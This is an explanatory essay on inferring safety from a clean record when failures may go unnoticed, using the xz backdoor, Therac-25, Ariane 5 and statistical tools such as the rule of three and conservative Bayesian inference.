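# Inferring safety from a clean record when near misses were caught by luck

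## The argument from a clean record, and the case of the xz backdoor

People judging whether a system is safe usually start from its record. If a bridge has carried traffic for forty years, or an AI model has answered the public's questions for a year, and nobody has reported a particular harm, they conclude that the harm is unlikely. This inference is often sound, and engineers, regulators and insurers could hardly work without it. It goes wrong when failures leave no trace, or when luck is the reason nobody got hurt. Some AI test incidents in 2026, for instance, went unnoticed at first.

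A *clean record* is a period of operation in which nobody recorded an incident, whether or not one occurred. An *incident* is a failure that caused the harm in question. A *near miss* is an event that could have ended in that harm but did not. An *unnoticed failure* is a failure that nobody recorded, whether or not it did harm. *Exposure* is the amount of operation that a record covers, counted in trials, hours, users or attacks. The *failure rate* is the true number of failures, recorded or not, per unit of exposure.

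Written out, the argument from a clean record runs like this:

1. The system faced the hazard, for long enough or often enough that a weakness would have led to a failure.
2. If the system had failed, someone would have noticed and recorded it.
3. Nobody recorded a failure.
4. So the failure rate is low.

Anyone can check the third line by reading the log. The argument's weaknesses are mostly in the first two lines. A lock can have a clean history because no burglar has tried it or because burglars have picked it without leaving a scratch, so the owner can't tell from the history alone whether it would stop one. The *detection probability*, *d*, is the chance that someone notices and records a failure once it has occurred. People who cite a clean record seldom state a figure for *d* and tend to assume it is close to 1.

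The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the system will stay the same. Its conclusion is about the system as it was during the record, but people want to know about the system they are going to use. If the two differ, the record is partly that of a different system.

A *chance discovery* happens when someone or something not set up to look for a failure finds one anyway. It undermines the claim that someone would have noticed a failure, because that claim relied on the people and tools whose job was to catch failures, and they missed this one. The exposure was real and the log was kept honestly, but the log was empty for some time before the discovery while the failure was present. That casts doubt on every other empty period in the log that the same people and tools produced.

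### How the backdoor got in

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and its library, liblzma, is part of most Linux installations. Lasse Collin designed the file format with others between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software more or less alone and, as far as anyone knows, unpaid. Just Security's *Software Backdoor is a Wakeup Call for Cybersecurity* credited the software with more than 15 years without a security defect.

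Russ Cox, a programmer, pieced together what happened next in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. More patches followed, and they look fine in retrospect. In the spring of 2022, users calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the list that work was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied on 8 June that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do and this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and asked why Collin didn't pass the project on. Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes, used to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

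By the end of December 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and on 18 March 2023 Tan built a release for the first time. Two days later Tan changed the settings of oss-fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, so that its bug reports on xz went to Tan. In July, for those tests only, Tan turned off a feature that the backdoor would later rely on. Cox concedes that this change alone may have been innocent.

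Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that Tan had created and signed the release files for both versions.

Tan had disguised most of the malicious code as binary test files in the public repository and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release files. When a Linux distribution built its package from those release files, the script inserted the code into liblzma. From there, the code took over a step in how sshd, the program that lets administrators log in remotely, checks a user's key.

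Whoever held the matching private key could then run any command on the machine without logging in. In NPR's *One engineer may have saved the world from a massive cyber attack* (2024), the engineer who found the backdoor said such an intruder could have shut down a bank's systems or stolen the data on them.

### Who had shipped it

Linux distributions are organisations that assemble Linux and its thousands of components into a system people can install. They usually test new versions with volunteers before adding them to the stable releases that most servers run. The two backdoored versions of xz had reached the volunteers but not the stable releases.

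Debian had the affected packages in its testing, unstable and experimental branches, but Bonaccorso (2024) reported in Debian's *xz-utils security update* that no stable version was known to be affected. According to Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024), the packages were in Fedora Rawhide, a development version, and the Fedora 40 beta, though the company believed the malicious code had not taken effect in the Fedora 40 builds. Red Hat Enterprise Linux, its commercial product, never had them. Meissner (2024) reported in *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* that openSUSE shipped them to Tumbleweed and MicroOS users from 7 to 28 March. SUSE's enterprise version did not include them.

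Tan and others were pressing for wider adoption. On 25 March an account called Hans Jansen, which had supplied part of the groundwork the year before, asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, which it did on the 27th. Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on the 28th.

### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was testing changes to the database PostgreSQL when he found the problem "accidentally", as he wrote on the social network Mastodon under the name AndresFreundTec. He gave more detail as andresfreund (2024) in *A backdoor in xz*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN. He was timing small pieces of work and wanted as little other activity on the machine as possible, to avoid disturbing the measurements. He saw sshd processes using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the logins they were handling failed immediately because of wrong usernames. A profiler traced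 the time to liblzma but could not match it to any named function, which made him suspicious. He then recalled that a few weeks earlier, after some package updates, his automated database tests had produced an odd warning from valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors. "Really required a lot of coincidences," he added.

Freund told Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March, and the next day published *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) on a public security mailing list. In the post, he reports that a failed login took 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. He also says he is not a security researcher.

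Just Security repeats a slightly different version of the story that circulated afterwards, in which an engineer noticed that his logins were half a second slow and got curious. Freund had already said on LWN that he didn't notice anything while logging in. The difference matters for *d*. If the slow login was the clue, then every administrator who used a test version of Debian that month was a possible detector, and one of them might eventually have looked into it. Far fewer people were possible detectors on Freund's account, because the detector had to be quieting a machine for benchmarks, think stray processor use worth profiling, and remember an unexplained error from weeks before.

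Freund's warning was not quite the only one. Cox records that Red Hat's distributions began to show valgrind errors on 4 March, at the function where the backdoor started. Organised testing therefore picked up a symptom more than three weeks before Freund reported anything. On 8 March Tan, the maintainer the testers trusted, published a supposed fix that gave them a plausible explanation for the errors. Cox calls it an effective misdirection. The next day Tan swapped in new backdoor files that removed the errors.

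A change to systemd, a component that many distributions use to start and manage programs, might also have stopped the attack. On 5 March its developers, who were trimming dependencies and knew nothing of Tan, accepted the change, which removed systemd's dependence on liblzma. Because sshd loaded liblzma only through systemd's library, Cox judges that the change would have defeated the attack if it had reached the distributions before the backdoor did.

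### Near miss, or an incident nobody saw?

Reuters called the episode a near miss in a report by Satter, *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge*. That is probably right, but it depends on nobody having used the backdoor in the weeks before it was discovered. A failure certainly occurred, because the backdoor passed every check between its author and the computers of people who installed test versions of Linux. If anyone used it, that failure was also an incident. Meissner wrote that openSUSE did not know whether anyone had. He advised Tumbleweed users whose machines accepted remote logins from the internet to reinstall from scratch, because the backdoor was so sophisticated that searching the machine itself would probably not reveal a break-in.

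If the attacker entered a server running the backdoored version in the middle of March and left quietly, xz was an incident that nobody noticed. The case for calling it a near miss is that an attacker who had spent more than two years on the project had good reason to wait for the stable releases. This is a guess about motives, and nobody has a log that could confirm it, so the label "near miss" itself relies on the assumption that someone would have noticed a break-in.

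### Two lessons from the same event

Within about two weeks people had drawn two lessons from the discovery, and they point in opposite directions.

The first is that open review worked. *Is xz actually an open source success story*, a post on the blog of Tidelift, a company that pays open-source maintainers, says that "xz shows the open source model working." Anyone could inspect the code, someone outside the project did, and the distributions withdrew it before it had spread. The post argues that if a spy had taken a job at a software company and planted the same thing in closed code, the chance of anyone noticing in time would have been far lower. Several specialists interviewed for DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) agreed. Tobie Langel, a consultant and board member of the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, said that Freund could never have carried out his investigation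 on a proprietary program.

This argument has some merit, but Freund found the backdoor by measuring a running machine, not by reading source code, and part of the malicious script was missing from the public repository that a reviewer would normally read. Openness helped later, when he had a suspicion and wanted to investigate it fully. Tidelift's post also makes only a comparative claim. Open projects may well catch more planted backdoors than closed ones do and still miss most of them. For example, they could catch one in ten while closed projects catch one in a hundred.

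The other lesson is that more backdoors must be undiscovered. When a commenter on LWN asked whether people would be so lucky the next time, AdamW (2024) replied in *A backdoor in xz*, "Or were we so lucky the last time it happened?" Gynvael Coldwind, who had just published an analysis of the malicious scripts, wondered how much else remained hidden if this had been found by accident. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) went further in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, writing that, given how lucky the detection was, he believed operations of this kind had succeeded before.

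That inference also requires that other people have tried. If Tan's was the only serious attempt ever made, the luck involved in catching it implies nothing about hidden successes. Schneier clearly thinks there have been many attempts, and he is probably right. Some evidence for this comes from Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), who reported on 15 April, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, that strangers with little previous involvement had asked to become maintainers of a popular JavaScript project, much as Tan had. The OpenJS team had seen a similar pattern at two other projects. Nobody gained access to the OpenJS project, whose security policies worked as intended. These cases make it more likely that attempts are common. But people noticed them early and on purpose, so they fit poorly with the view that such attempts mostly go unseen.

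Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council, another of DFRLab's interviewees, said it made him nervous that security so often seems to depend on a single alert analyst. But he pointed out that lone analysts make good stories, and that the impression may come partly from which discoveries get reported.

A person can hold both lessons at once. A week after his first post, in *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024), Schneier wrote both that open source was the reason an engineer found the problem in time and that it "seems impossible" that the operation was unique. Where the two camps disagree, they disagree about the size of *d* and the number of attempts. Everyone accepts the same facts about Freund, but those facts are consistent both with reviewers catching most planted backdoors and nearly missing this one, and with reviewers catching only a few, including this one. Choosing between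 these possibilities requires outside information about how many people try to plant backdoors and how often checks succeed when somebody tests them.

### How much a clean record should move a judgement

Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds. If a system is four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, the odds of safety are 4 to 1, which is a probability of 4/5. The rule is then a multiplication:

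odds of safety after the evidence = odds of safety before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is unsafe:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | safe) / P(evidence | unsafe)

The vertical bar means "given that the system is". A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however reassuring the evidence feels.

Suppose a system is either safe and will not fail this year, or unsafe and has an 80% chance of failing once. Before the year starts, someone thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The year passes and the record is clean.

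If somebody is sure to notice any failure, a safe system yields a clean record with probability 1 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5, so a clean record raises the odds of safety from 1:1 to 5:1 and the probability from 50% to 83%.

If people instead notice only one failure in ten, the unsafe system still fails with probability 0.8, but the chance that it fails and somebody records the failure is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so its record is clean 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 1/0.92, about 1.09, and the same clean log raises the probability of safety only from 50% to 52%.

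The chance *q* that an unsafe system fails during the period grows with exposure. In this simple set-up, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is 1/(1 − *qd*).

| Chance that an unsafe system fails (*q*) | Detection probability (*d*) | Chance of a clean record if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 63% |
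| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 0.08 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 52% |

The last two rows match because *q* and *d* enter the formula only as a product. A system that often faced the hazard while almost nobody watched gives the same weak evidence as one that people watched perfectly but that almost never faced it. The premises about exposure and noticing must therefore both hold, since a high value of one cannot make up for a near-zero value of the other.

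The starting odds matter too. Someone with good reason to start at odds of 1 to 9 that the system is safe ends at 5 to 9, a probability of 36%, even with perfect detection. The record multiplies the odds by five, as before, but the system is still more likely to be unsafe than safe.

Real systems have a range of failure rates rather than being simply safe or unsafe, but the same point applies. A clean record is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would probably have produced a different record. The practical question is therefore what the log would look like if the system were unsafe.

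The test versions of Debian show what the record of a compromised system can look like, because they were compromised for about a month. From 26 February, when Debian first took in version 5.6.0, to 28 March, an administrator looking for reports of a backdoor would have found none. The log of a compromised machine differed from that of a sound one by some wasted processor time and a few memory errors, which the maintainer had explained away. The backdoor was designed to be hard to detect. Freund's post describes how the code checked for certain debugging tools and stayed inactive when it found them, which he took for an attempt to make analysis harder. Unlike rust in a beam, a backdoor is hidden deliberately, and the better the attacker hides it, the lower *d* becomes and the closer the likelihood ratio of the clean record gets to 1.

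The same calculation applies to a remark by Aeva Black, who headed open-source security at the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Black told DFRLab that CISA had seen no compromises resulting from xz, "so, yes", this was the open source model working. But if the attacker had broken into a few test machines in March, CISA would very probably still have seen nothing, for the reason Meissner gave. The absence of reported break-ins hardly changes the odds that there were any. A better reason to doubt that the damage was large is that the two versions were installed mostly on test machines and were out for less than five weeks before the distributions pulled them.

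## What zero recorded failures can show about the failure rate

Suppose somebody notices and records every failure, so that *d* is 1. (Unseen failures can only weaken the conclusions below.) A record without failures then sets an upper limit on the plausible failure rate, and the limit falls as exposure grows. Calculating the limit takes a few lines of algebra, but whether the algebra applies depends on what the record covers, and engineers have made some famous mistakes in judging that.

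### What the record has to cover

Safety engineers call this kind of argument *proven in use*. They make it when they hope to justify a new use of an existing product, such as an off-the-shelf component in a safety system, by its service history. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains when that history counts as evidence. A program that gets the same inputs from the same starting point does the same thing every time, so it isn't obvious how statistics can apply to software failures. The paper's explanation is that the faults are in the program from the start and the outside world triggers them at random. If the triggers are rare, independent and equally likely at any time, failures occur at a steady average rate and ordinary statistics apply.

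This requires past conditions of use to be typical of future ones. The units that built up the record must be alike, and a unit usually counts as a different component once somebody fixes a bug in it. Somebody must be able to observe every failure and must record it, along with how long each unit ran and when it was out of service. Schäbe and Braband remark that these are the textbook requirements for any good statistical sample, but they are still demanding. For instance, XZ's 15 years without a security defect belonged to versions that did not contain the backdoor. An AI model that its developer keeps updating raises the same problem.

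Their first example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. They consider how a proven-in-use argument would have looked on 2 June 1985, the day before the first overdose. They lack detailed usage figures, so they guess that there were 100,000 treatments by early 1987, half of them before the first overdose. They then count those 50,000 earlier treatments as 50,000 hours of flawless operation, which is generous because they assume a machine treated 20 patients a day. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires 300,000 hours before a product can claim even the lowest of its four safety levels, so the clean record was much too short.

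The clean record may also reflect easier conditions. On these guesses, all six overdoses fell in the second half of the machine's use, which would have had a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the failure rate had been constant. One of the two faults that Schäbe and Braband describe may explain this. It appeared only when an operator typed one unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice, so the machine became more dangerous as operators gained experience. The usage figures are too rough to prove this, but nobody could have foreseen the possibility from a log of hours and failures.

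Ariane 4 flew 116 times between 1988 and 2003, and none of its three losses came from the unit that measured the rocket's motion. Ariane 5 reused that unit and its software, and because it had worked well, engineers cut back on testing. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, the new rocket's greater horizontal acceleration produced a number too large for the software to convert. The programmers had left that variable unprotected because they thought its value was physically limited or had a large safety margin. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the autopilot treated their diagnostic output as flight data. Even a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the problem, because none would have followed Ariane 5's path.

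### The rule of three

Now take a record that does meet the conditions. It consists of *n* independent trials, each with the same unknown chance *p* of failure, and no failures. The chance of getting such a record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean record would be a fluke, and statisticians conventionally rule out values of *p* that would make it a fluke of less than 5%. The highest value they keep is the one that solves

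(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996, or very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A later article, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations.

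After 1,000 trials and no failures, the rule puts the 95% upper limit at 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.299%. The limit is easier to interpret alongside the other failure rates that could have produced the same record:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 500 | 14% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% |
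| 1 in 200 | 0.7% |

A system that fails once in every thousand uses, on average, would pass a 1,000-use test without a failure more than a third of the time. Even if the failure rate is no higher than 0.3%, a million uses could produce about 3,000 failures.

The best-known medical example is a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new dye described 167 patients with no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new dye's reaction rate, which is twelve times the old dye's rate. The old dye would also have had a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the report is hardly any evidence that the new dye is better.

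The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, a blog post that derives the rule in the same way, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and concludes that fewer than 15% of pages have one. A commenter was puzzled that 200 clean sentences and 200 clean pages both lead to a figure of 1.5%. The reply was that one is a rate per sentence and the other a rate per page. Dividing a record into smaller units can make it look more impressive because the upper limit per unit falls, but the number of units still to come rises by the same factor, so the division adds no information about the book.

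Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, according to their estimate as quoted by Smith (2018) in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Kalra and Paddock also considered other targets, some of which would need hundreds of billions of miles.

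Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires covering 275 million miles without a death. They would have to be more than four times as safe to have an even chance. A larger fleet would finish sooner, and *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) calculates that 10,000 cars would need six weeks. But putting 10,000 cars on the road is itself a large deployment, and the test was supposed to come before deployment.

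### From a ceiling to a forecast

The rule of three is derived by assuming a failure rate and calculating how likely the record would be at that rate. People often read it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, but a probability for the rate itself requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible rate was before anyone saw the record.

A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* trials without failure, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial will succeed. This is *Laplace's rule of succession*. After 1,000 trials without failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1 in 1,002.

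That seems comforting, but few people care about only one more use. Under the same prior, the chance that the next *m* trials all succeed is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the chance that the next 100 will also be clean is 91%. The chance falls to just over 50% for the next 1,000 and 9% for the next 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived a similar result for software that runs continuously. Under their prior, which is meant to represent ignorance of the failure rate, software that has run for some number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for as many hours again without failing. A clean record alone supports a confident forecast only over a period much shorter than the record.

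The uniform prior is a strange way to represent ignorance, however. It puts half the probability on failure rates above 50%, and no radiologist believes that a new dye is as likely as not to harm most patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), showed that the choice of prior matters more than usual when the failure count is zero. The several priors that are supposed to express no information all give about the same answer when there are plenty of failures, but for the 167 patients the 95% limit ranges from 1.8% down to almost zero.

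They recommend using what people already know. Someone might expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and think it 95% likely that the risk is less than five times as high. After the 167 clean patients, that person's 95% upper limit is 0.11%, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives. This reasoning is sensible, but most of the reassurance comes from the prior, which had already put the limit at 0.75%, lower than the patients alone could have brought it.

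Deliberately choosing a high estimate of a test's error rate may look cautious, but it can make a real illness seem less likely. Smith, one of Winkler's co-authors, faced this problem when his newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives, so the test had no recorded false positives. The rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate implies a chance of less than 2% that she was ill. Winkler and colleagues used a prior informed by medical experts and got 5.3%.

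### Rates too low to test

Some systems must be more reliable than any feasible test can show. Regulators of civil aircraft commonly ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without a failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also be free of failures.

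Prior belief can make up for limited testing only if it already supplies nearly all the confidence required. Littlewood and Strigini consider software that must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure and has passed a 1,000-hour test. They look for priors that would lead an observer to accept it. One such prior gives the software, before the test, a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test raises the figure by about four percentage points. The other priors they try require even more initial confidence.

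Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

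One way to get by with less testing is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the trend of improvement. But the faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and the remaining ones rarely appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. When Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for one experimental program, it reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.

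The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most of them agree on. If the versions fail independently, three mediocre programs make a very reliable system. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for everybody. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably turn up no joint failure. Testers who took that as proof of independence would estimate a system failure rate several hundred times too low.

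The lowest failure rate that testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for, so no single limit applies to every system. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that people kept quoting their earlier paper as having set such a limit, often at a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test that would otherwise take an extremely long time can be finished in 16 months. Faster computers have made such simulated tests much cheaper since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini accept that, but say it is then uncertain whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are themselves correct.

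### Taking the worst prior that fits

Although so much depends on the prior, an assessor who can't defend one in detail can use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the result from the one that makes the system look worst.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example with software that acts only on demand, like an emergency shutdown system. Before testing, an assessor is 75% sure that the software fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. The requirement is less strict, at 1 in 10,000. The assessor has no view on how the probability is spread within those ranges.

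If the tests are independent, the worst prior turns out to be simple. It puts the whole 75% exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% only just on the wrong side of 1 in 10,000. In other words, it makes the good system as bad as the stated beliefs allow and the bad system as good as possible. A clean record then does the least it can to tell them apart, and the likelihood ratio is

(0.99999/0.9999)^*n*

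After 10,000 tests without a failure, the odds that the system meets the requirement grow by a factor of about 2.5, from 3 to 1 to a little over 7 to 1, a probability of 88%. After 40,000 tests without a failure, they exceed 100 to 1. A fairly modest prior belief and a long but possible test can therefore justify real confidence in a moderately low failure rate.

The method can also give a worst-case probability of getting through a given number of future demands without failure, as Strigini and Povyakalo showed in 2013 for one simple set of beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, found a general solution that allows for any number of stated ranges and for records that contain failures. With a uniform prior, about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will be free of failure requires 4,602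 clean demands. When they kept only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges and took the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they drew the ranges. The roughly tenfold difference came from details of the prior that few assessors could defend. If the ranges allow too much probability of a high failure rate, then after a single failure no number of clean demands can restore the target confidence.

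### When the tests resemble one another

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Real trials often aren't, because a car that meets one icy bend tends to meet several, and a blind spot in a test generator affects every test. Salako and Zhao asked what happens if the assessor only suspects that the trials are dependent. The table continues their example with a 5% prior belief that successive tests tend to have the same result.

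| Tests, all without failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt about that |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 1% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises for a while and then collapses, even though no failure has been recorded. The worst prior puts the 5% on a bad system whose tests are perfectly correlated, so that if the first one passes, they all do. Such a system is almost as likely to pass a million tests as to pass one. A good system that fails once in 100,000 demands should have failed about ten times in a million. A long enough clean record is therefore better explained by useless tests than by a good system.

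The collapse comes partly from the method's pessimism, since the worst prior never allows the good system's failure rate to be lower than 1 in 100,000. Most people who saw a million clean tests would suspect that it was lower. If the assessor is instead 75% confident that the software has no faults, confidence levels off at about 94% rather than falling. More testing of the same kind cannot raise it further, because a perfect system and a useless test produce identical records. The assessor has to examine the test itself, and Salako and Zhao mention that the inputs may all be easy or the checker may be missing failures.

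A few failures can sometimes support more confidence than none. If tests were perfectly correlated, they would all pass or all fail, so a record with a handful of failures among many successes rules out perfect correlation. In an example with self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao found that confidence could then climb towards certainty, whereas a record without failures would eventually undermine it. This gives a reason for many testers' instinct to distrust a test that nothing ever fails. However, each failure greatly increases the amount of failure-free operation needed afterwards, and the benefit disappears if the assessor strongly suspected correlation to begin with.

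### What evidence about the design can add

If testing can't show that aircraft software fails no more than once in a billion hours, perhaps the other work engineers do to certify it can. They review requirements and code, trace one to the other, and sometimes prove properties mathematically. DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical.

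Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, gave the reply a mathematical form. Reviewing code doesn't measure a failure rate, but it can justify some probability *f* that the software contains no dangerous fault whatsoever. If *p* is the chance that faulty software fails on a given demand, then

chance of no failure in *n* demands = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

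The second term shrinks as *n* grows, but the first stays constant. If *f* is 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many flights it makes. Testing can't provide such a lower bound, because the chance of failure-free operation it can support falls as future exposure grows.

The regulator still wants protection in case the software is in the other 1%, and the operating record can help provide it. There are perhaps a thousand test flights, compared with a hundred million or more flights in the life of an aircraft type. Rushby and colleagues argue that the design evidence and test flights need to justify only about the first six months with a small fleet, not the whole lifetime. If those months pass without failure, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet. This fits the earlier result about forecasts, because the record at each stage has to support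 only a limited step beyond itself, but it also means that early passenger flights serve as tests.

The argument depends on whether anyone can justify a figure like 0.99. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini doubted that even a mathematical proof could do so. A proof may contain an error, and the formal description of the system it applies to may leave out something about the world, as the Ariane engineers' assumptions did. Some software is also too complicated for anybody to believe it is free of faults. Salako and Zhao accept that a simple reactor protection system might be fault-free, but not a self-driving car, because the car relies on machine learning, so both *f* and the floor are zero for the car.

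Where *f* could be high, the natural evidence for it is the track record of the method that produced the software. Littlewood and Strigini also apply Laplace's rule to that record. If a method has produced ten systems and all ten were good enough, the chance that the next one will be is 11/12. Reaching 99% would take 98 comparable systems, all of them good enough. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in 2011, they found that the industry was still not collecting the figures, including how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

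## Allowing for failures that nobody noticed

The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only some failures, a clean record puts an upper limit only on the rate of noticed failures, and the true failure rate may be much higher.

### Dividing by the detection probability

Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the failure rate and *T* the exposure, so that the system fails λ*T* times on average. If people notice each failure with probability *d*, independently of the others, they record λ*dT* failures on average. When failures occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance that they record none is

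e^(−λ*dT*)

Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives λ*dT* ≈ 3. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore

λ ≈ 3/(*dT*)

Suppose a machine runs for 10,000 hours and nobody records a failure. If people notice every failure, *d* is 1 and the limit is 3 failures per 10,000 hours. If they notice only one in ten, *d* is 0.1 and the limit rises to 30, or about one failure every two weeks. To lower the limit to 3 again, the machine would have to run for 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, without a recorded failure.

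As with *q* and *d* earlier, only the product of λ and *d* matters, so these three very different machines would produce logs that look alike:

| Failures per 10,000 hours (λ) | Detection probability (*d*) | Average number recorded | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 37% |

The chance of recording one failure, or five, is also the same in every row. Someone who starts out thinking the last machine is as likely as the first will therefore still think so after a million hours of logs. A longer log lowers the limit on the product, but only information from outside the log can show whether the system is reliable or the observer is missing failures.

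### A detector that may see nothing

The formula treats *d* as a known number. Often the worry is that the detector doesn't work at all, like a smoke alarm with a flat battery. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a detector sees nothing, and that otherwise it catches every failure. A safe system then produces silence for certain. An unsafe system produces silence whenever the detector is blind, so at least 20% of the time. If *m* is the average number of failures that an unsafe system would have had by now, the likelihood ratio of silence is

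1/(0.2 + 0.8e^(−*m*))

| Failures expected if unsafe (*m*) | Likelihood ratio, detector certainly works | Likelihood ratio, 20% chance that it is blind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | astronomically large | 5.0 |

Silence, however long, can raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of at most five, so someone who starts at even odds can never become more than 83% confident that it is safe. If the detector is as likely to be blind on a safe system as on an unsafe one, a long silence also raises that person's probability that it is blind from 20% to 33%, because a blind detector would be silent too. Salako and Zhao found a similar limit for tests that might be useless.

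Testing the detector raises the ceiling, but waiting longer doesn't. If someone holds a smoking match under the detector and it sounds, the battery isn't flat, so the 20% drops out of the calculation.

### Measuring the detection probability

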